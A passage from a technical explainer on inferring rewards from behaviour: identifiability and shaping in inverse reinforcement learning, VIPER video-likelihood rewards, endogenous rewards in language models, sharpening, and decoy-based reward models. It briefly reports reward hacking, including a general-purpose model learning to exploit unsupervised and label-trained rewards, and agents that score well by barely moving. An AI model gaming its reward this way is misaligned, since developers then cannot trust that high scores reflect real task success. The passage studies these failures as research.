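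Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Every reward that fits the noisily rational walker has the same best policy in the original corridor, so a developer can use any of them to train another walker there. But suppose somebody builds a wall between cells 3 and 4. If the learned reward depends only on the cell and the direction, the shaped version still gives 1.8 for going right from cell 3, so a walker trained on it will push against the wall forever. If the reward also depends on where the step leads, the recordings contain no example of a push that leaves the walker in cell 3, so the network's output for that step could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the data may leave the expected reward completely unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones.

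Shaping is less of a problem for text when a developer only wants to rank complete answers. Without discounting, it changes the total reward of every complete answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it can change the score of an unfinished answer by any amount. A token-by-token reward inferred from writing can therefore rank finished answers correctly and still give credit to the wrong tokens.

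### Why a second setting helps

Counting equations shows why more recordings from one setting cannot remove the ambiguity. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s).$$

The corridor has three inner cells and two directions, so there are six such equations. They have nine unknowns: six rewards and three values of $V$. More walks make the left-hand sides more accurate but do not add equations. A second setting with the same rewards adds six equations and only three unknowns.

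For a less patient walker, for instance, the two rewards in the table predict different behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking directly to the right end is worth 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 under the shaped reward and 0.5 under the original, while walking left is worth 0 under both.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for maximum-entropy agents, two discount factors or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can identify the reward up to an added constant, provided the combined equations leave no other freedom. The corridor fails this condition because its two halves are mirror images, which makes one of the twelve equations for its twelve unknowns redundant. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the observer could add 1 to the reward for each step into an end, add 1.45 to each step from cell 2 or 4 back to the middle, and subtract 1.4 from each step out of the middle without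 changing the walker's behaviour at either discount factor. A third discount factor would reveal the change. Cao and colleagues also warn that nearly redundant equations magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

Amin and Singh show that if an agent is perfectly rational, an experimenter who can freely choose its environments needs only a few to identify its reward up to scale and an added constant. The choice of environments matters as much as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid layouts that share a reward. Learning in one layout recovers a reward that works in both, but learning only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

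If only one setting is available, an assumption can supply the missing equations. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state. In the corridor, this removes three unknowns and leaves six equations for the remaining six. Kang's example is a study of bus maintenance that treated the cost of replacing the engine as known. An engine has a price, but most human actions don't, so their rewards would have to be guessed. The guess can't be checked against the recordings, because every choice of values fits them equally well.

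Human comparisons can also show which reward is right. Suppose someone compares a clip of the step from 3 to 4 with a clip of the step from 4 to 5. They should usually prefer the second clip if the original reward is right, since it gives that clip 1 and the first 0, and the first clip if the shaped reward is right, since it gives that clip 1.8 and the second −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward for every possible transition.

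### Separating goals from planning

All these results take the agent's way of planning as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and every pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits it perfectly. A walker who always goes right might be any of these:

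- It wants the right end and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the right end and always picks the worst action for doing so.
- It wants nothing and goes right whatever the reward.
- It enjoys each step right for its own sake and never looks further ahead.

Any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. Observing the behaviour in new environments may not settle which pair is right, because a walker that has the opposite of a rational walker's reward, and acts to minimise it, behaves the same as the rational walker in every corridor.

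Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation that the walker wants nothing and goes right regardless adds only a few lines to a program for the policy, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the perverse walker is about as simple as the sensible one.

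The true account of a human being is probably longer than these degenerate explanations, because it has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate explanations.

They do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. One such assumption, noisy rationality, rules out the walker that works against its own goals and the walker that wants nothing. It may not rule out a walker that likes stepping right, because that preference can be a shaped version of a reward at the right end, but observing the walker in a second setting can help tell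 the two apart.

The harder problem is that people are not noisily rational, and the observer has to decide which departures count as mistakes. One approach is to build known biases into the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models of people who discount the future inconsistently or dislike risk. Another approach is to learn the planner separately, for instance from tasks whose reward the observer already knows. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two steps and, as Skalse and Abate report, found serious practical difficulties.

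Other kinds of data can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls against a confident Bob. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her reasoning would show which is true, because it would reveal whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer can tell what the parts of her reasoning stand for. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and using it requires assuming that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly. Human comparisons depend on the same assumption.

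### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rewards rank all policies the same way at 0, are almost unrelated at about 0.5, and rank policies in opposite ways at 1.

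Misjudging how reliably the agent pursues reward is harmless. If the walker is twice as sensitive to reward as the observer assumes, the observer infers rewards twice as large, which rank policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. If the potential in cell 4 of the corridor is $x$ instead of 2, entering the cell from cell 3 adds $0.9x$ to the reward and leaving it subtracts $x$. These cancel for a walker with a discount factor of 0.9, but if the walker's discount factor is really 0.89, each visit brings a net gain of $0.01x$. With $x=2$ the gain is 0.02, which hardly matters next to a reward of 1 at the end, but with $x=1{,}000$ it is 10 and outweighs everything else. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 has no evidence against either value of $x$.

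This is a worst case. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. That is reasonable if the learning method favours modest rewards and the true reward is modest. The later paper acknowledges that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, but the restricted set would have to contain the true reward.

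A small mistake about the environment has the same effect. An observer who believes that the floor is never slippery has no evidence about the reward for slipping. If the floor is even slightly slippery, a large enough error in that reward can reverse the ranking of policies.

Small errors in the estimated policy can also change which policy the inferred reward makes best. A walker with $b=0.01$ steps towards the reward 50.25% of the time. Moving the reward to the other end changes the chance of a step right by only half a percentage point but reverses which policy is best. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because a large shaping term can make the reward's values large while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

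These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often. The simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which some inferred rewards were worse than the prior, are better evidence of how often it happens. Testing the model on further recordings from the same setting won't reveal an error that shaping hides, because the rival rewards predict those recordings equally well. A developer has to examine the learned reward itself, or test it in a setting where the rival rewards predict different behaviour, such as the corridor with a wall in it.

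## Using the likelihood of a continuation as the reward

A developer can train a predictor on recordings of good behaviour, then reward new behaviour with the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives it. This is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, and it needs no model of how the demonstrators planned. However, it works only if what they usually did was good.

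### Rewarding an agent for looking like an expert

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version for video called VIPER. They trained a video model on recordings of experts and then froze it. An agent learning the same task produces its own frames $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and earns a reward for each new one:

$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t).$$

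Here $k$ sets how many earlier frames the model sees. The experts' videos do not have to include actions or rewards.

An agent that maximised this reward alone would aim for the single most probable video, which can look nothing like a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, about 600 usually come up heads, but the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. They therefore try to make the agent's whole distribution of videos, $q$, match the model's distribution $p$. The KL divergence measures the mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

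$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)]+H(q).$$

The first term on the right is the expected total reward from the video model, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the agent's videos. VIPER replaces the entropy with an exploration bonus. In one version, the agent gets the bonus for reaching situations where several learned models of the environment make different predictions about what comes next.

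The tests covered 28 tasks: 15 in simulated control, 7 Atari games and 6 with a simulated robot arm. Compared with agents trained on the true reward, VIPER did slightly worse on the control tasks, came close on Atari and did better on the robot-arm tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long series of correct actions and the video model gives feedback at every step. The video model also provided a usable reward for one combination of robot arm and task that was missing from its training videos.

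The experts in the control tasks and games were agents trained on the true reward, and Escontrela and colleagues kept only the best 50 or 100 of every 1,000 episodes. So the true reward shaped both the experts' policy and the selection of recordings. The results show that a video model can transfer a reward from an expert to a learner, but they provide little evidence about ordinary video.

### What a video model also rewards

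Likelihood depends on everything in the frame, including details that don't matter to the task. In the Pong recordings used to train the video model, the expert never conceded a point. When a learning agent's opponent scored, the scoreboard showed a score that never appeared in those recordings. The reward then became noisy, and the agent played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the model made the learned policies more stable.

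Standing still can also be highly probable. The robot arms in the recordings started slowly, so neighbouring frames were almost identical, and agents learned to barely move. Using only every fourth frame helped. In the control tasks, removing the exploration bonus made the agent's behaviour collapse.

A subtler problem is that the reward favors predictable states when the recordings contain randomness. Suppose experts often walk through a room where one of four lights flashes at random. Even a perfect predictor gives each flash a probability of 1/4, so the agent receives $\ln(1/4)=-1.39$ for every flash it sees and could receive close to 0 by staying in a dark room. The entropy term would cancel this difference exactly, because four equally likely flashes have an entropy of 1.39. The exploration bonus may not, because once the models have all learned that the flashes are random, their predictions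 no longer differ. Escontrela and colleagues list this problem among VIPER's limitations.

Later work has concentrated on other weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) tests VIPER on learners that don't look like the expert. VIPER still worked reasonably well when the learner's colour changed, but its performance collapsed when the learner had a thicker body. Yang and colleagues' method, XIPER, uses a second network to redraw the learner's frames in the expert's style before scoring them. XIPER beat VIPER and two other methods on most of the simulated tasks, though small errors in the redrawing could still ruin tasks that need precision, such as balancing a pole. On a real robot arm, XIPER's scores tracked the true reward, but Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on the arm.

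Other methods replace raw likelihood with a different reward. *Dream2Reward* (2026) predicts what successful progress would look like and compares the robot's actual movement with that prediction. It also describes Diffusion Reward, which scores behaviour by the certainty of a video model's predictions about what comes next. Another method uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to judge the frames. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), such judges generalise better but sometimes hallucinate, which gives the learner misleading rewards.

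### A reward inside every language model

For text, a language model already serves as the predictor. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) argues that any language model trained to predict the next token contains a general-purpose reward model, which it calls the endogenous reward.

Their derivation starts from the model's *logits*, the numbers $f(s,a)$ that it assigns to each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$. The model turns them into probabilities with

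$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{f(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{f(s,a')}.$$

This is the formula for the agent in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the logit $f$ in the place of the action value $Q$. Both methods also choose their numbers to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so the logits of a trained language model are a valid solution for $Q$. (Li and colleagues include a scale factor, set to 1 here.)

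The reward follows by running the agent's equations backwards. In text, the next state is certain and there is no discounting, so an action's value is its reward plus the value of the next state. Subtracting the latter gives

$$r(s_h,a_h)=f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})=\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1}).$$

For a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, we add up the rewards of its tokens. Each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last token is 0. What remains is

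$$r(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks complete answers only by their probability.

The rewards of individual tokens are less meaningful, because next-token prediction doesn't fully determine them. Adding 5 to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prediction loss is the same. The change is again a case of potential shaping, since it raises $V$ in that state by 5, which lowers the reward of the token leading there by 5 and raises the reward of the next token by 5.

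The derivation also works for any text, whatever its writers wanted. Applied to the coin-tossing walker in the corridor, it gives a reward of $\log(1/2)=-0.69$ per step. A direct walk to either end scores −1.39 and a four-step walk −2.77, so the derived reward describes a walker that prefers shorter walks and has no preference between the two ends. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the derivation and concludes that pretraining builds a reward reflecting the logical consistency of the data, but the derivation doesn't require the data to be consistent.

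### What the theorems assume

To connect the endogenous reward to the true one, Li and colleagues assume that the writers were noisily optimal for the true reward, exactly as the maximum-entropy model defines it. Under this assumption, a better answer is always more probable. How well the endogenous reward matches the true one then depends on how well the language model has learned the writers' probabilities.

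Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context, and let $H$ be the length of the answers. Their first theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry probability that one answer is better than another. The probability calculated from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{H\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The log-probability of each answer is wrong by at most $H\varepsilon$, so the difference between two answers is wrong by at most $2H\varepsilon$. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, which gives the bound.

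For answers of 500 tokens, keeping the error below 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0004. Every token's probability would have to be within about 0.04% of the writers' probability, even for rare tokens in strange contexts. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bound is 2.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be off by more than 1.

The second theorem bounds how far the true returns of two policies can fall below the writers'. For the language model itself, the bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because small errors at each token give the answer a chance of going wrong that grows with $H\varepsilon$, and an answer that goes wrong can lose up to $H$ in reward. For a policy that maximises the endogenous reward, the bound grows only with $H\varepsilon$, because the error in a whole answer's reward grows at most with $H\varepsilon$.

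The theorem compares two upper bounds, and the policy with the lower bound need not do better. It therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning improves on the original model, although Li and colleagues present it as a proof of this. The theorem also assumes that the writers were noisily optimal for correctness. The policy that maximises the endogenous reward always gives the most probable answer, and if that answer is a popular misconception, the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply.

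### How well likelihood picks the better answer

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench. The table compares its accuracy with that of a reward model trained on preferences and that of the same Qwen model asked whether each answer is correct. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
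| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Asking "Is the answer correct?" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward had the highest average of the eight methods compared, mostly because of its results on chat. In maths and code it did little better than guessing. It did no better than guessing on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, which is to be expected if likelihood reflects both style and substance.

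The model in this test had also been instruction-tuned, meaning a developer had trained it further on examples of good answers. Its probabilities therefore reflect that developer's choices as well as the raw web text, so the test cannot show how much the web text contributed.

The endogenous reward responds to instructions. With a prompt describing the preferences of academics, it picked the preferred answer in 77% of academic pairs and 53% of entertainment pairs. With a prompt about entertainment, it did so in 30% of academic pairs and 72% of entertainment pairs.

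In a third experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%. In their example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from staying on topic rather than from better mathematics.

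### What optimising likelihood does

How can a model improve by training on its own probabilities? Let $p$ be the original model and $q$ the model in training. If the developer adds an entropy bonus of equal weight to the reward $\log p(y)$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)]+H(q)=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This is the formula behind VIPER, and its maximum is at $q=p$. The best policy is the original model, so training changes nothing.

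Developers more often use a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight $b$, the objective can be rearranged as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-b\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)^{1+1/b}}\right].$$

The maximum is where $q$ is proportional to $p^{1+1/b}$. At $b=1$, training squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes probable answers more likely and improbable ones less likely, whether or not they are right.

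| The original model's probabilities | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.6, one wrong answer 0.4 | 60% | 69% |
| Right answer 0.3, one wrong answer 0.7 | 30% | 16% |
| Right answer 0.3, seven wrong answers 0.1 each | 30% | 56% |
| Right answer in six wordings of 0.1 each, one wrong answer 0.4 | 60% | 27% |

In the third row, the right answer gains despite its low probability because the errors are spread over many different answers. The right answer loses in the last row, even though it has most of the probability, because the model can word it in many ways and likelihood scores each wording separately.

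A smaller penalty has a stronger effect. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, which means an exponent of 101 if the reward is the plain log-probability. This exponent puts nearly all the probability on the most likely answer whenever that answer has a clear lead. They also prove that a second round of training adds nothing if the first fully maximised the reward. With a KL penalty of $b=1$, however, further rounds would continue to $p^4$ and $p^8$, making the model more confident each time without new evidence.

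### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this effect *sharpening*. They accept that a model cannot create information by training on itself, but argue that it contains knowledge that is hard to extract. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. After training on likelihood, the model can produce the results of this search without repeating it for every question.

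Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, takes little compute but can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding takes the second opening, because its total probability is 0.6, and misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer when that answer's probability is above 1/2, so a model needs only moderate sharpening for greedy decoding to work.

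Sharpening by sampling takes more samples the less often the original model produces its most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a developer needs on the order of a thousand samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities can avoid needing this many samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid it for some simple families of models.

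They drew up to 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. It often beat greedy decoding too, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 answers. In every combination, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

With weak models, the most probable answers were often wrong, so drawing more samples could lower accuracy. The method also favoured short answers, because every additional token lowers the total log-probability. GPT-3.5 did worse on school mathematics because these short answers left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the length generally gave larger gains. So did choosing the most common final answer, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in several ways.

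Huang and colleagues then trained models on the answers selected this way. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on the MATH benchmark, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run.

Sharpening does not require training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, repeatedly rewrote parts of an answer and tended to keep changes that made the answer more probable, aiming to sample from $p^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ above 1. On mathematics, base models sampled this way without further training nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning, and they beat those versions on some other tasks. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate a sharpened distribution. With one answer per question, the trained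 model achieves 94% of the gain that the untrained model gets from 16 candidates.

It is less clear that $p^\alpha$ itself is the right target. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the published sampling methods do not reach this distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that simply keeping the most probable partial answers reproduced most of those methods' gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match $p^\alpha$ much more closely, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. They found an advantage over simpler methods only when the original model was already reasonably good at the task, which fits the first two rows of the table above.

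### Can a reward model add anything?

Sharpening is useful, but it adds no information about the reward, because neither a reward model nor extra samples can supply what the data lack. The same limitation applies to ordinary reward models trained on human preferences. A developer could instead train the language model directly on those preferences.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions. In practice, the route through a reward model does better. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after direct training on preferences, and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Training a reward model on the same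 preferences and using it to rank new summaries for further training raised the rate to 59.3%.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains this by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function, so the reward model makes better use of limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies. As evidence, the paper reports that a small reward model ranked a large language model's summaries about as well as a large reward model did.

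This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests support it. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan. Using a reward model raised the win rate only slightly, from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second scored each summary by its overlap with a hidden reference text, so a perfect judge would need to know the text that a perfect writer would produce. Here the reward model gave no improvement. The tests are well designed, though the first also changed the length of the task and the source of the preferences.

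The argument relies on a separate network that learns a simpler function from the data, so it does not apply to the endogenous reward, which is the language model's own log-probability and exactly as complicated as the language model. In this case the two routes are provably the same, which is why the entropy bonus led back to $p$. The remaining benefit is the computational one that Huang and colleagues describe.

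The reward can give the learner new information if the predictor has had access to data that the learner has not. Suppose a student model with starting distribution $p_S$ is trained on the log-probabilities of a teacher $p_T$, with a KL penalty of weight $b$ towards $p_S$. The optimum is proportional to $p_S\,p_T^{1/b}$. If there is one right answer and one wrong answer, and the student gives the right one a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 90%, then training at $b=1$ raises the student's probability to 79%. If the student were its own teacher, that probability would fall to 16%. In VIPER, the teacher is a video model trained on videos of experts, which the agent was not trained on.

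A reference answer can also bring in information from outside the model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning by the log-probability that the model then assigns to a correct answer someone has supplied.

### The probability of a verdict

A language model can also predict what a grader would write about an answer. It may assign a high probability to a fluent mistake as the continuation of a solution, yet a low probability to "correct" as a comment on that mistake. In the RM-Bench results, asking the model for a verdict scored lower on average than the endogenous reward but higher on the hard pairs (57.8% against 49.4%).

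Li and colleagues treat such verdicts as a special case of their theory, but their argument for ranking by log-probability doesn't apply to them. When the model comments on an answer, that answer becomes part of the prompt, so the term $V(x)$ differs between the two answers and no longer cancels.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use verdicts to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model gives each sign. To score the claim that the first error is at step $j$, they add the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$.

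Suppose a solution has two steps. The language model assigns probability 0.9 to a plus after the first step and, given that plus, probability 0.7 to a minus after the second. It therefore assigns probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the second step being the first error, 0.1 to the first step being wrong, and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to both steps being right.

Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones and their signs serve as examples for the later ones. Under joint scoring, giving every solution the same error position can produce a high score even if the position is wrong, so they had to correct for this. They then train a separate network to choose the error positions with the highest joint scores. The training uses no human labels for the steps and no correct final answers, although the model that supplies the probabilities had already been instruction-tuned.

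On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the trained network beat the same language model scoring each solution separately. On olympiad problems, the F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 29.4 to 42.7. The gain fits the view that a language model contains judgements that a single query does not reveal.

When choosing among eight solutions from another model, the network reached an average accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine process reward models trained with labels. This comparison does little to distinguish the methods, because they are all within a percentage point of one another. Perfect choices would have scored 69.1%.

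The reinforcement learning results are more informative. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two specialised mathematics models with the unsupervised reward alone and saw no sign of *reward hacking*, in which a policy finds ways to score well without solving the problems. The smaller model's average accuracy was about four points higher than after training on whether the final answer was correct. With the larger model, a reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions failed in fewer than 50 iterations. However, a general-purpose model eventually learned to exploit both rewards, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why the unsupervised one was usually more robust.

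## Telling the true continuation from mismatched ones

A likelihood reward favours common phrases, because they are probable after almost any text. A reward model can instead learn from the same recordings to pick out the true continuation of a prefix from among *decoys*, which are continuations of other prefixes. A phrase's being common then doesn't raise its score, since it appears just as often among the decoys. Fan and colleagues trained reward models this way on mathematical web pages, without human labels, and tested whether the models could recognise good answers.

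### Turning web pages into comparisons

Fan and colleagues join the pages into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of chunk $i$ are the prefix $p_i$, and the other 1,024 are its continuation $r_i$. The reward model is a language model with a new scoring layer, whose weights start out random. For a batch of $B$ chunks, it scores every prefix with every continuation. The Bradley–Terry loss then treats the true continuation as the winner of a comparison with each of the others:

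$$L=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}\log\Big(1+e^{\,s(p_i,r_k)-s(p_i,r_i)}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the score, and each term is small when the true continuation scores well above the decoy. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

The main experiments used only 11 million tokens of text. The project's *reward-scaling* page on Hugging Face has two datasets of about 7,000 rows each. One pass through one of them gives roughly 220 batches and 220,000 comparisons. The model processes about 340 million tokens in total, because it takes each prefix with all 32 continuations in its batch.

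The method would work on any text, but Fan and colleagues chose mathematical text to separate gains in mathematics from gains elsewhere, such as in safety. One of their sample pages has a problem about the height of a room, followed by similar problems about boxes. Another is a forum discussion of why light takes the path it does. Given the start of the first page, the reward model has to score the remaining box problems higher than the rest of the discussion about light.

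The full loss also includes a centring term, with a weight of 0.01:

$$L_{\text{centre}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}s(p_i,r_i)^2+\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}s(p_i,r_k)^2.$$

This term penalises large scores, because Fan and colleagues did not want the model to give them to such noisy data. Almost every continuation in the dataset follows just one prefix, so a network that told the true continuations from the decoys could keep lowering the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the gap between their scores. The penalty limits that gap. If the network separated the two perfectly, the gap would settle at about 3.4 with a penalty weight of 0.01 and at about 5.2 with a weight of 0.001.

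Fan and colleagues also ran a preference-trained Skywork reward model on a sample of the same text. It scored the true continuations about 4 points above the decoys on average, which shows that a model trained on preferences also gives higher scores to text that follows from the prompt. Their own model had a similar gap, but the similarity means little because the size of their model's gap depends on the weight they chose for the penalty.

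### The ideal score

What would the network learn with unlimited data? Take a prefix $p$ and two possible continuations, $a$ and $b$. Let $\mu(a\mid p)$ be the probability that $a$ is the true continuation of $p$, and let $\nu(a)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ as a decoy. Training compares the two continuations in both roles:

- $a$ is the true continuation and $b$ the decoy with probability $\mu(a\mid p)\,\nu(b)$.
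- $b$ is the true continuation and $a$ the decoy with probability $\mu(b\mid p)\,\nu(a)$.

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted odds of $a$ beating $b$ equal the actual odds, which are the first probability divided by the second. Since the predicted odds are $e^{s(p,a)-s(p,b)}$, taking logarithms gives

$$s(p,a)-s(p,b)=\log\frac{\mu(a\mid p)}{\nu(a)}-\log\frac{\mu(b\mid p)}{\nu(b)}.$$

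One function satisfies this equation for every pair at once:

$$s^*(p,r)=\log\frac{\mu(r\mid p)}{\nu(r)}+\phi(p).$$

The fraction is a *density ratio*, meaning the probability of an item under one distribution divided by its probability under another. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove this result and a closely related one for their own version of the method, which scores image captions. The formula omits the centring term, which pulls all the scores somewhat closer to zero.

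The offset $\phi(p)$ can be any number, because every comparison is between two continuations of the same prefix. The centring term fixes the offset by making the average scores of the true continuations and the decoys sum to zero. The offset doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. Fan and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that using relative rewards removes any offset that depends only on the prompt.

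### A measure of fit

If the decoys are continuations of unrelated texts, $\nu(r)$ is how common $r$ is in the whole collection. The logarithm of the ratio is then the *pointwise mutual information* between the prefix and the continuation. It is positive if the continuation is more common after this prefix than elsewhere, zero if equally common, and negative if less common.

Unlike a likelihood reward, this reward divides by $\nu(r)$. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of 1% after every prefix, while a specific remark has a probability of 0.1% after one particular prefix and 0.001% overall. After that prefix, a likelihood reward gives the stock phrase a higher score because it is ten times as probable. The pointwise mutual information is 0 for the stock phrase and log 100, or 4.6, for the remark.

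A high score therefore means that a continuation fits this prefix better than it fits others, not that it is good. For example, a response that repeats a question's unusual words fits that question and few others, even if it doesn't answer the question.

The division can also remove information about the reward that the recordings contain. Suppose the reward in the corridor is at the right end, and every walker knows this and heads there with $b=2$. All the walks start in cell 3, and the prefix shows only the colour of the walls, which is unrelated to where the walker goes. Inverse reinforcement learning would soon place the reward at the right end. But walks to the right end are as common among the decoys as among the true continuations, so the ratio is 1 for every walk, and the ideal score is the same for both ends.

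### When quality cancels

The same thing can happen to the quality of an answer. Suppose 90% of the continuations of a geometry prefix are also about geometry, compared with 50% of all continuations in the collection. Suppose also that 80% of continuations are correct, regardless of prefix or topic.

| Continuation | Probability after this prefix | Probability as a decoy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
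| Geometry, correct | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Geometry, wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Other topic, correct | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Other topic, wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 |

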